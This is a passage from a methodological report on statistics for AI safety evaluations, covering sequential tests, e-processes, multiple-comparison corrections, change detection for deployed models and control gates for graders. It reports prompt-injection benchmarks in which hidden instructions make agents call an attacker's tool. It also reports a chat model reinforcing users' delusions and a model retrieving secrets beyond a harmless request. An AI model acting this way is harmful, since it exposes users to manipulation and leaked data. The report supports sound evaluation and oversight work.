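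Betting on scenarios instead of runs can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose all 1,000 of Model A's runs had been scored and 28 contained events. Betting on each run separately would leave the gambler who guessed 2% with about $14,000. Betting on scenarios would leave about $46 if the events came from 28 different scenarios, and only $11 if they occurred in all four runs of seven scenarios. In the last case, the evaluators couldn't reject a rate of 1% with this bet.

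Model B's upper limit also rises. After 50 scenarios without an event, it is 12.9% with the money spread evenly across possible rates and 7.1% with most of it on low rates. After 250 scenarios without an event, the limits would be 3.4% and 1.9%. These limits hold for any intraclass correlation, so the evaluators don't need to assume a value. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar approach to test how models read stock charts, with an e-process that allows for blocks of related results.

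To compare two models, the gambler can bet in each scenario on $D$, the share of Model A's runs with an event minus Model B's share. If the gambler stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of their wealth, the bet multiplies that wealth by $1+\lambda D$. Suppose Model A had 28 events, Model B had 10, and no scenario had more than one event. With the default bet sizes that Khosravi and Huo use for ranking models, from 3% to 50% of the gambler's wealth, $1 would grow to only $2.80. Staking everything on each scenario would turn it into $29. A two-sided test needs $40 to declare a difference, because each direction gets half of the 5% error. In the previous section, nearly the same counts did cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary after five looks, with an assumed design effect of 1.9.

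### What the new evaluation systems guarantee

Several systems published in 2026 apply these ideas to language models. They differ in what they estimate and what they require from evaluators.

Khosravi and Huo's system ranks models that answer the same questions. For each pair, one gambler bets that the first model is better and another bets that the second is. The system discards an ordering of the models once the average wealth of the gamblers betting against it reaches 20. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. This guarantees a 95% chance that all the reported rank ranges are correct at every look.

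Their simulated leaderboard had six equally good models, 2,000 questions and 200 looks. Ordinary rank intervals were wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the new system. With a single planned look, the ordinary methods were wrong in under 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused their higher error rate.

They also applied a faster version to the recorded answers of 395 models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each model belonged in the top three. Most of the models were far from the top three, so they were easy to rule out. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it needed 31%. Halfway through a different test, ARC-Challenge, the system could not yet separate any of those twenty. The guarantee holds only if evaluators fix the list of models in advance, ask the questions in random order, and don't choose questions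 in response to results.

*CELEUS* lets evaluators choose questions as they go. It estimates one model's error rate from a large pool of questions when checking each answer is expensive. A smaller model predicts the errors, and the system is more likely to check an answer when the estimated chance of a wrong prediction is higher. Weights based on each question's chance of selection stop these choices from biasing the estimate. To reach an interval 5 percentage points wide, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a plain e-process (3,242 instead of 8,144 on MMLU). An earlier system, Cer-Eval, used the same data to learn how to group questions and to compute its intervals. In a simulation designed to expose the problem with this reuse, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

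The guarantee covers the interval at any stopping point, but early stopping can still bias the single best estimate. *CELEUS* also widens its interval to allow for the choice of questions in the pool. With the paper's settings, the allowance is 0.6 points either way for a pool of 68,221 questions and 9.4 points for a pool of 250. The method would therefore be a poor fit for the worked study, which has only 250 scenarios.

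Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right. Their confidence sequence covers the new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Poor predictions make the sequence narrow more slowly but don't invalidate it. In their tests on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random was often as good as the more elaborate rules and sometimes better, so evaluators can start with random selection without losing much.

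Other systems rank models from people's preferences between two answers. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents SERPANT, which chooses the next pair of models as in a tournament. It limits the chance of ever falsely claiming that one model beats another. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the allowed error equally among all ordered pairs. Six models make 30 ordered pairs, so a claim at the 5% level requires a wealth of 600 instead of 20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) runs two e-processes for each pair, one for each possible winner, and chooses prompts based on earlier judgments.

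*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) argues for sequential testing with Pocock's method, but its guarantee requires the number of looks to be fixed in advance. The paper applies the method to 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points avoided 80% of the evaluation. In 1,000 comparisons between leading models, the sequential method found a significant difference in 76%, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Some of that gain came from extra data, because the sequential comparisons could continue to the full benchmark of 14,400 examples. The paper does not correct for testing many pairs.

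### Making a fixed-sample test sequential

Any-look methods usually have less power than a test designed for one look. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations, a standard deviation of 1 and a true average of 0.3. The ordinary z-test has a 91% chance of detecting that the average is above zero. A standard sequential test has a 79% chance if the true average is known in advance, and a 47% chance if it has to be learned from the data.

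Koning and van Meer prove that this loss is avoidable at the planned end of a study. Any valid test of $N$ observations has a sequential version that gives exactly the same answer after all $N$. At each earlier point, the sequential version reports the chance that the planned test will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true:

$$\phi_n=\Pr(\text{planned test rejects}\mid\text{first } n \text{ results},\ \text{null true}).$$

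This number is the conditional power from the previous section, calculated as if there were no effect. It starts at the test's false-positive rate and moves towards 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, its changes average zero, so its average is the same at any stopping time.

Suppose the evaluators plan 1,000 independent trials and will reject a rate of exactly 1% if they see 16 or more events. That test has a false-positive rate of 4.8%. For Model A's running totals, the sequential version gives:

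| Look | Events so far | Chance of reaching 16 events if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 188 | 7% |
| 2 | 10 in 388 | 57% |
| 3 | 15 in 588 | 98% |
| 4 | 20 in 788 | 100% |

By the third look, the planned test is nearly certain to reject. By the fourth, it is certain to, so the evaluators can stop. If they had decided in advance to stop whenever the chance of rejection exceeded 98%, the false-positive rate would be at most 4.8% divided by 0.98, or 4.9%. Koning and van Meer trace this kind of rule to Lan and colleagues in 1982.

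An unfinished result is also useful if the study has to end early. If the money runs out at the second look, a new study can collect fresh data and test the same null hypothesis at a significance level of 57%, and the false-positive rate across both studies is still at most 4.8%.

Wider any-look intervals remain common partly because this method needs a planned end, which a monitoring study may not have. The method also tends to reach full rejection late. In the example, the gambler who guessed 2% passed $20 at the second look, two looks before the planned test was settled. For many tests, including the z-test, full rejection is impossible before the end because a single extreme result could still reverse the outcome.

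The method is also harder to apply when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. For example, "Models A and B have the same rate" is true for any shared rate, so the evaluators need a valid test for each possible shared rate and have to report the lowest $\phi_n$ among them. Koning and van Meer note that it is not always clear which tests to choose. A confidence interval also needs a test for every possible value of the difference between the rates.

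### The Bayesian position

Many Bayesians reject the idea that repeated looks require a correction. Suppose one evaluator plans 200 trials and sees 3 events, while another plans to stop at the third event and happens to reach it on trial 200. The probabilities of their results, for a true rate $p$, are

$$\binom{200}{3}p^3(1-p)^{197}\quad\text{and}\quad\binom{199}{2}p^3(1-p)^{197}.$$

The two expressions differ only in a constant that doesn't involve $p$. The constant cancels when an evaluator updates a prior, so both evaluators reach the same posterior. Bayesians argue that this is right, because the same trials gave the same results and the evaluators' private intentions are not evidence about the model.

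The posterior also stays calibrated under repeated looks if the true rates across many studies follow the prior. In that case, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time, whatever stopping rule the evaluators use. Among studies that stop with a 95% posterior probability that one model is worse, that model is worse in 95% of them.

But the guarantee is an average over the prior and does not limit false alarms when two models are equal. A prior that spreads its probability smoothly over all differences assigns zero probability to a difference of exactly zero, so errors there don't affect the average. With a flat prior on the difference and normally distributed results, the 95% credible interval is the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. Evaluators who announce a difference whenever this interval excludes zero have a 14% chance of a false alarm over five looks, and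 are certain to raise one eventually if they never stop looking.

The disagreement is therefore about which error rate matters. A developer that tests hundreds of models and has a good prior may care most about how many of its announcements are correct. A regulator that must treat each company fairly may want a limit on false alarms that applies whatever the true rate is.

The two approaches share much of their mathematics. The wealth in the beta-binomial mixture is a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. With a uniform prior, the confidence sequence keeps every rate whose posterior density is more than one-twentieth of its prior density. For Model B's 200 trials without an event, it extends to 4.1%, while the usual 95% credible interval from the same prior ends at 1.8%. Bayesians can therefore limit false alarms by stopping when the Bayes factor against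 a fixed null rate reaches 20. The limit doesn't automatically hold when the null hypothesis covers a range of rates and the Bayes factor averages over them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s optstop software uses a Bayesian model to stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is significant. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), it tracks the width of a 97% credible interval for each test item and for each combination of model and task. By default, it also stops when the width has levelled off. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends randomising the order of the tasks and first running the software in "shadow mode", where it records when it would have stopped but lets the evaluation finish.

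Pilditch tested optstop this way in nine settings, each with about 200 items run ten times. Stopping once the interval was 5 percentage points wide would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. Savings would be smaller in a study that planned fewer runs of each item. The comparison doesn't measure how often repeated looks would produce a false alarm.

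Stopping when the interval is narrow enough introduces less bias than stopping at a significant result, but it can still mislead when events are rare. The interval for a yes-or-no behaviour is narrower when fewer events have occurred, so a study stops sooner if few events happen to occur. With a uniform prior and independent trials, a 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide after about 83 trials without an event. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 43% chance of producing no events in 83 trials.

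As a safeguard for this, when the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the stopping rule. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch reports a separate test of it. For the worked study, evaluators would also need a much smaller target width, since an interval 5 points wide can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

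### Choosing between planned looks and any-look methods

Evaluators should use planned looks if they can fix the maximum number of trials in advance and make sure nobody acts on the results between looks. O'Brien–Fleming is the usual choice. If the only reason to look early is curiosity, they can complete the planned trials and test once.

Evaluators should use an e-process or a confidence sequence if the study has no fixed end, if results appear on a live dashboard, or if someone outside the team can decide when to stop. These methods are also safer when evaluators are unlikely to keep to the planned schedule, for example because a bad result in the first week would lead people to demand daily updates. Evaluators still have to choose the bets, or the rule for setting them, before they see the data.

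The worked study has five monthly looks and at most 1,000 trials per model, so planned looks suit it. If the evaluators expect to continue after the fifth month, they could split the 5% error allowance from the start, with 4% for the planned looks and 1% for an e-process that runs alongside them, for example. The e-process would then need to reach 100 instead of 20, and the total false-positive rate would stay within 5%. Adding the e-process only after an inconclusive fifth look, with a new 5% allowance, could nearly double that rate.

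## Following many models, new releases and unannounced changes

The worked study has six models, including A and B, which make 15 pairs. If the evaluators measured three behaviours and compared every pair at all five looks, they would run 225 tests. If all six models behaved identically, an uncorrected 5% threshold would still produce about 11 false positives on average. A boundary for repeated looks corrects for the five looks but not for the 45 comparisons made at each one.

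The simplest remedy is to plan fewer claims. A customer choosing between Models A and B needs one comparison, not 15. Combining all the behaviours into one score also reduces the number of claims, but it can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in models before and after harmful training. Two of the seven shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, so that the final results would not come from the data used to choose them.

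### Any false claim, or the share of false claims

Suppose the plan includes one more test for each model, after the fifth month, to check whether its rate is above 1%. The p-values below are one-sided and are calculated after dividing both events and trials by 1.9 to account for the design effect.

| Model | Events / trials | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
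| A | 28/988 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| C | 22/1,000 | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| D | 21/1,000 | 0.018 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| E | 19/1,000 | 0.042 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| F | 12/1,000 | 0.38 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| B | 10/1,000 | 0.56 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the evaluators would name four models. But if all six had a true rate of exactly 1% and their results were independent, the evaluators would have up to a 26% chance of naming at least one.

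*Holm's method* limits the chance of making any false claim to 5%. The evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here they name Model A and stop at Model C. The method works because, if $m_0$ of the models are within the limit, the first of their p-values in the list has a threshold of at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of these $m_0$ p-values falls below $0.05/m_0$ is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

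*Benjamini–Hochberg* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of claims that are false, counting a study with no claims as zero. With $m$ tests, the evaluators find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and make the claims with the $k$ smallest p-values. That gives claims about three models, A, C and D. The 5% is an average over many studies, so it does not mean that each of the three claims has a 95% chance of being right.

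Holm suits a public accusation that a company exceeded a limit. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening to decide which models to test further, where one wasted follow-up in twenty is tolerable. Unlike Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg has the weakness that easy discoveries loosen the threshold for doubtful ones. Adding ten comparisons with tiny p-values would raise Model E's threshold from 0.033 to 0.044, and Model E would become a discovery with no new data about it. The list of tests therefore has to be fixed in advance.

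*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether three models solve fewer problems when their own earlier replies stay in the conversation, and used Holm's method to correct for the three tests. The p-values were 0.001, 0.013 and 0.125 before correction and 0.004, 0.026 and 0.125 after it, so the drop was statistically significant for two of the models.

If the evaluators could also make claims at any of the looks, they first have to adjust each p-value for the repeated looks, for example by using the adjusted p-values from planned boundaries. They can then apply Holm's method across the models.

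### Related tests and tests that keep arriving

The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related. Tests of six models on shared scenarios probably qualify, because an unusually tempting batch of scenarios raises every model's rate. Comparisons between pairs of models may not qualify. If Model B's rate is high by chance one month, that weakens the evidence that A is worse than B and strengthens the evidence that B is worse than C.

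*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) removed this requirement with a version called *e-BH*. It applies the same procedure to the reciprocals of e-values, the betting scores from the previous section, and its guarantee holds however the tests are related. Lindon recommends it for software releases, where engineers may watch hundreds of related measurements at once. However, e-BH has less power. With six tests, a single claim requires an e-value of 120. The bet on scenarios in the previous section gave Model A about 46 at best, so e-BH would not name any model.

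A team that tests every new release doesn't know how many tests there will eventually be, so it can't divide by $m$. *Online* methods give each test an allowance when it arrives. The e-LOND method, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), sets the allowance for test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t=0.05\,\gamma_t\,(D_{t-1}+1),$$

where the $\gamma_t$ are fractions fixed in advance that add up to 1 and $D_{t-1}$ is the number of discoveries so far. The team claims a difference if the e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. This keeps the false discovery rate within 5% after any fixed number of tests, however the tests are related.

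The allowance can shrink quickly. If $\gamma_t$ falls with the square of $t$, the tenth test needs an e-value of about 3,300 with no earlier discoveries and about 820 with three. Fractions that shrink more slowly are better for teams that expect many releases. *e-GAI* (2025) presents newer methods designed to assign the allowances more efficiently.

### The highest of several rates

Model A has the highest observed rate of the six, at 2.8%. If all six had a true rate of 2% and their results were independent, the highest observed rate would also average about 2.8%, because the model with the highest observed rate is usually one whose result is above its true rate by chance. This exaggeration grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of trials. As with repeated looks, a stricter threshold doesn't remove it.

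An ordinary comparison between two models is also invalid if they were chosen because they scored highest and lowest. At the fifth look, the test statistic for Model A against Model B was 2.17, which passed the planned threshold of 2.04. That result is valid because the customer had named those two models beforehand. If the evaluators had picked them as the highest and lowest of six, the threshold would have been about 2.85 even with a single look.

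Partial pooling, which hierarchical models use, pulls each rate towards the group average. The six rates average 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.59 points. Comparing the squares of these figures suggests that about a quarter of the variance between the models is real, so the estimate for Model A moves three-quarters of the way to the average, to 2.1%. Six models are too few to measure this share well, and if half of the variance were real, the estimate would be 2.4%. Testing Model A on new scenarios would avoid the problem.

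### A new release is a new model

Pooling results across versions can produce a rate that is wrong for all of them. Suppose a model has an event rate of 0.5% for four months, and a new version in the fifth month has a rate of 3%. With equal sample sizes each month, the pooled rate would be 1%, with a reassuringly narrow interval. The new version's count therefore has to start from zero.

The evaluators then have to decide whether they need to know if the new version's rate is below a fixed limit or if it has risen. Checking it against a limit requires trials only on the new version. Detecting a rise requires a comparison with the old version, so they should run both side by side on the same new scenarios while the old one is still available. A small comparison is not enough, because by the earlier power calculation, 200 trials per version would reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the new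 rate were above 9%.

A model can be updated without changing its name, so the name alone doesn't justify reusing an old result. OpenAI published separate safety evaluations for an August update to GPT-5.6. Behaviour can also change direction between releases. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores models' style on a scale where GPT-4o is zero. GPT-5-Chat was wordier than GPT-4o, at 0.23, but GPT-5.1-Chat (−0.85) and GPT-5.3-Chat (−0.58) were less wordy.

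In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety and trust scores change between generations of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They tested three generations of each family on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, using three prompt wordings. The average absolute change between consecutive generations was 8.00 percentage points, and 47.5% of the changes were falls. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

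The average ignores direction, so it would be above zero even if nothing had changed. Fan and colleagues therefore simulated results in which every generation of a line had the same true score. The average change in these simulations was 2.22 points, so the observed figure was 3.60 times as large. They present this ratio as a measure of size, not a significance test. The simulation treats all results as independent, but the real results were not. The models answered the same questions, which reduces chance variation, and each model's scores under the three wordings are related, which increases it. The researchers kept only total counts, so they could not do a paired analysis.

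The ratio matters mainly for claims about other, similar questions. The models always gave their most likely answer, so an unchanged model should score almost the same when it repeats the same 200 questions. Nearly any change on those questions is therefore real. The audit covers models with at most 12 billion parameters and mostly modified versions of the benchmarks, so 8 points is not a forecast for larger commercial models. The audit still supports the paper's advice to repeat the tests on every materially new release.

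### Accepting one version after another

Developers often approve a new version if it is not much worse than the one before. If they allow the rate of a forbidden action to rise by 1 percentage point with each release, five releases could take it from 1% to 6% without failing a check.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. Its rule accepts a rewrite only if the average score rises by at least a set margin and no category of task falls more than a set tolerance below an *anchor*. The anchor can be the current version's score, the starting score or the best score so far. Losses can accumulate across updates if the anchor is the current version's score. With the other two anchors, a category can lose no more than the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many updates the rule accepts.

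In one experiment, a small language model rewrote a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry tasks, with 50 accept-or-reject decisions per run. Under two rules that checked only the average, the score on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting value in 13 of 30 runs. Under rules that compared new scores with the starting or best score, this happened in none of 30 runs. Every loss had disappeared by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed all 13, although the prompts with the losses would have been in use for a time.

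The experiment could not show which anchor is best, because checking against the current version also prevented such losses in all 15 runs that used it. The evidence that losses accumulate comes from the mathematics and from longer simulations. In simulations where improving one category often harmed another, 20% to 58% of runs lost a category when anchored to the current version, compared with under 1% for the two fixed anchors.

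Hamm and Zhang also found that reusing a small test set exaggerates progress. With 10 questions per category, the reused set overstated the final prompt's gain by 6.8 points when the rewriting model could see the questions and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 per category, the overstatement was about 1 point. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing new questions for each decision, or by telling the people who modify the system only whether a version passed.

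The formal guarantee is too loose for rare events. With 1,000 new questions per category at each of 50 decisions, the allowance for estimation error alone is about 15 percentage points. For a forbidden action, developers would do better to compare the upper confidence limit on each version's rate with a fixed maximum.

### Changes that nobody announces

In 2023, researchers compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. But the test contained only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same fall as GPT-4. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* recounts that critics who tried other numbers got far better results and argued that the models' behaviour had changed, but not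 necessarily their abilities.

In a more recent case, behaviour changed under a single model name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with another project's from August. Both projects used the same 14 prompts to start 20-turn conversations with simulated users, who often had delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, which makes a difference in procedure or grading a less likely explanation. However, 14 conversations is a small sample, and two test dates can't show when the change occurred.

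Some changes also reverse. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 daily for the date its training data ended. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days it also rated the size of proposed reforms lower, at 3.41 out of 5 instead of 3.67. The six days were not all consecutive, so a single comparison before and after some date could have missed the difference.

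### How change detection works

Change detection starts with a *reference period*, which establishes normal behaviour. A *running statistic* then accumulates evidence of a departure from that behaviour, and the detector raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a *threshold*. Evaluators judge a detector by its *average run length*, the average time to a false alarm, and its *detection delay*, the time from a real change to the alarm.

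Suppose a team runs 50 new scenarios a day, once each, on a deployed model whose reference rate is 1%, and wants to notice a rise to 3%. The gambler from the previous section would triple their money after each event and lose about 2% after each trial without one. A gambler who started on the first day would lose almost everything during a long period without change, and would take months to recover after a real one. CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, solves this by topping the gambler up to $1 whenever their wealth falls below that:

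$$W_t=\max(W_{t-1},1)\times\begin{cases}3 & \text{after an event}\\0.98 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CUSUM is usually written with the logarithm of $W_t$, which turns the multiplications into sums.

Each trial adds at most $1 of new money, and the bets are fair when nothing has changed. The gambler's average wealth at the alarm therefore can't exceed the average number of trials before it. If the alarm sounds at $18,250, the average run length is at least 18,250 trials, or one year. This threshold is cautious, since standard approximations suggest that about $170 would also give an average of at least a year.

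The reference rate has to be accurate. If the true rate had been 2% all along, the detector with the $170 threshold would raise a false alarm after about three weeks on average. A team can guard against this by collecting a large reference sample and setting the reference rate near the top of its confidence interval.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

A detector with an average run length of one year can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and the average gives little information about when. A detector that sounds on the first day half the time and otherwise waits two years has the same one-year average. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that *e-detectors*, which are built like the topped-up gambler, cannot behave this way. With a threshold of $b$, their chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ trials is at most $t/b$. For the $18,250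 threshold, that limit is about 8% in the first 30 days.

The stricter alternative is to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, for example to 5%. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, do this by dividing a fixed sum of money among gamblers who start at different times, with no top-ups. The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a rise from 1% to 3% after one year, approximate delays in the example are:

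| Guarantee | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year on average to a false alarm | CUSUM, approximate threshold of $170 | 1 week |
| One year on average to a false alarm | CUSUM, guaranteed threshold of $18,250 | 2 weeks |
| At most 5% chance of ever raising one | A new gambler each day | 3 weeks |
| At most 5% chance of ever raising one | One gambler from the first day | 9 months |

A limit on run length suits a team that can investigate an occasional false alarm with little effort. The stricter limit is better if an alarm leads directly to a public accusation or to withdrawing a model. Smaller changes take longer to detect. With the $170 threshold, detecting a rise to only 2% would take about three weeks.

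Checking a threshold set by trial and error takes many streams in which nothing changed. Şenol calculates that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% after 12 such streams with no alarm, and as high as 78% after two. Şenol also found that when a detector averages 20 results from a model with 80% accuracy, a single check can reliably detect only falls of about 24 percentage points or more. Pooling 18 parallel conversations reduces that minimum to about 5 points.

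### Tracking 189 endpoints

The tracking study by Chauvin and colleagues, described near the start of the report, shows how these choices work on a large scale. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x", requested one token (a short fragment of text) in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared the average log-probabilities in two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They flagged a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

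The rule flagged 37 changes across 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the changes involved models with publicly available weights. The researchers had no record of when providers actually changed anything, so nobody can calculate the rule's false-alarm rate, its delay or the number of changes it missed. The count alone is weak evidence of real changes, because a detector with an average run length of one year would have produced about 43 false alarms over the same 42.8 endpoint-years. The size of the jumps is better evidence, since chance fluctuations rarely reach 12 standard deviations. Comparing adjacent windows could miss a gradual change, because both windows would move together.

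In the laboratory, the researchers knew which models had changed because they had made 290 altered versions of five open models themselves. The method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs. For models without these probabilities, *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the generated text, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

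These methods take few resources, but a flagged change may not affect behaviour, so they are best used to decide when to run a proper behavioural test. That test should cover the settings in which people use the model. Kaplan found that harmful training had almost no visible effect on one model's answers when it reasoned first, but a clear effect when its reasoning was off.

Xie suggests that after an alarm, a team can review recent outputs, switch to an older version or suspend a feature. If the behavioural test confirms the change, the team needs a new reference period.

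## Control gates: checks to pass before reading a rate

The methods so far assume that the test recorded what the model did. When that assumption fails, the result can look good. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran a benchmark that measures how often hidden instructions make an agent call an attacker's tool. In four of their runs, the model server couldn't accept the message format and rejected all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% for each of these runs, even though no model saw any of the tasks.

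Control gates are pass-or-fail checks meant to catch such failures before anyone interprets the rates. A run that fails one yields no measurement, which is different from a rate of zero. "Control gate" is a descriptive label rather than a settled term. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses "gate" in much the same sense, for a yes-or-no criterion that ends an analysis when the data don't meet it. But Bounite and Iklassov use the word for a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, so a report should define it.

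### Five gates for the worked study

The order of the gates matters because each one relies on those before it. For example, nobody can judge a grader using output from a broken test environment. The pass marks below suit the worked study and are not general standards.

| Gate | Failure it catches | Pass mark | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test harness intact | Requests that never reach the model, broken tools, crashes | Each model completes a simple permitted task and loses at most 10% of its attempts | Repair the harness and repeat the month's batch for all six models |
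| 2. Positive controls detected | Missed events | At least 18 of 20 known events flagged | Repair the grader, test it on new controls and regrade the stored attempts |
| 3. Negative controls unflagged | False events | At most 1 of 300 known non-events flagged | The same, or have people check every flagged attempt |
| 4. Null test near zero | Differences caused by servers, settings or analysis code | Two samples of one model don't differ at the 1% level | Make no comparisons until someone finds the cause |
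| 5. Grader stable | A grader that has changed since the first look | At most 12 of 400 stored transcripts get a new label | Regrade every month's attempts with one version of the grader |

Model A lost 6% of its attempts in the first month, so it passes the first gate, but the imbalance with Model B still needs explaining.

The harness gate includes a permitted task because a model that can't use the tools will never misuse them. Bounite and Iklassov left out four models that would have looked perfectly secure because they produced no tool calls in the benchmark's format.

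Partial failures are harder to notice. When the researchers tested a defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the server rejected up to 71 of the 400 cases, and the benchmark counted each one as a failed attack. The defence seemed to make no difference, because attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time with it and 30.5% without it. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

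### Positive and negative controls

A *positive control* is a case known to contain the behaviour that the evaluation should detect. The simplest kind is a written transcript in which an agent takes the forbidden action, but this tests only the grader. A script that takes the action inside the real test environment also tests the tools and the logs. A model trained to misbehave tests still more, including whether the scenarios give an agent any reason to break the rule. Some controls should be subtle, because a grader that catches 20 blatant violations may still miss the ones that models commit in practice.

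A *negative control* is a case known not to contain the behaviour, so the evaluation should not flag it. For rare behaviours, negative controls matter more than positive controls. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that the strength of a convincing result depends mostly on how often it would appear if the claim were false. Suppose a grader flags 90% of real events and 2% of harmless trials. A real event is then 45 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless trial. Catching every real event would raise that ratio only to 50, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.2% would raise it to 450.

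Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, show why negative controls should use real model output. They tested whether six models make forbidden tool calls, such as reading patient records, and wrote code to recognise those calls. The code made no errors in 779 unit tests. They then gave the models 12 legitimate requests, repeated under many settings, and the code flagged 147 of the 3,887 runs (3.8%). The rate ranged from 0% (0 of 648 runs) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% (92 of 648) for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 7.7% when the system prompt encouraged tool use and 1.8% under a neutral prompt. Evaluators therefore need negative controls for every model and every prompt they use.

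Not all of these flags were mistakes by the code. In one control, the user asked only to check a logging setting. DeepSeek found it, then made a second call that returned the whole configuration, including secrets. Because a model can attempt something harmful even when the request is harmless, evaluators should measure the grader's own error rate on stored transcripts that people have already labelled. They can use live requests to measure how often the whole evaluation flags ordinary work.

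### Gates make mistakes too

A gate is a small test, so chance affects its result. If a grader must flag at least 18 of 20 positive controls to pass, one that detects 95% of events will pass about 92% of the time, and one that detects only 80% will pass about 21% of the time. With 100 controls and a pass mark of 88, the first grader passes 99.9% of the time and the second 2.5%.

Negative controls need more trials because the error rates that matter are so low. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless trials has a 67% chance of flagging none of 20. It passes less than 2% of the time under the table's rule of at most 1 false flag in 300 trials. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% passes 96% of the time under this rule, but one that wrongly flags 1% still passes 20% of the time and could double the apparent rate of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of trials.

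False stops also accumulate. If five gates each independently stop 1% of sound runs, about 22% of five-look studies will have at least one false stop. The rule of 18 in 20 alone would cause at least one false stop in about a third of these studies, even with a grader that detects 95% of events.

Retrying a failed gate undermines it, because the chance of at least one pass grows with each attempt. This chance follows the same formula as an any-of-*k* rate, which Kamitani and Shirakawa apply to researchers who try many analyses and report the best. The grader that detects only 80% of events has a 50% chance of passing within three attempts and a 68% chance within five.

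Rerunning can also bias the rate, because the same factor often affects both the rate and whether the gate passes. Suppose a grader is stricter in some runs than in others. In a lenient run, it flags fewer negative controls but also misses more real events. Evaluators who repeat the whole run until the negative controls pass will tend to keep lenient runs, so the reported rate will be too low.

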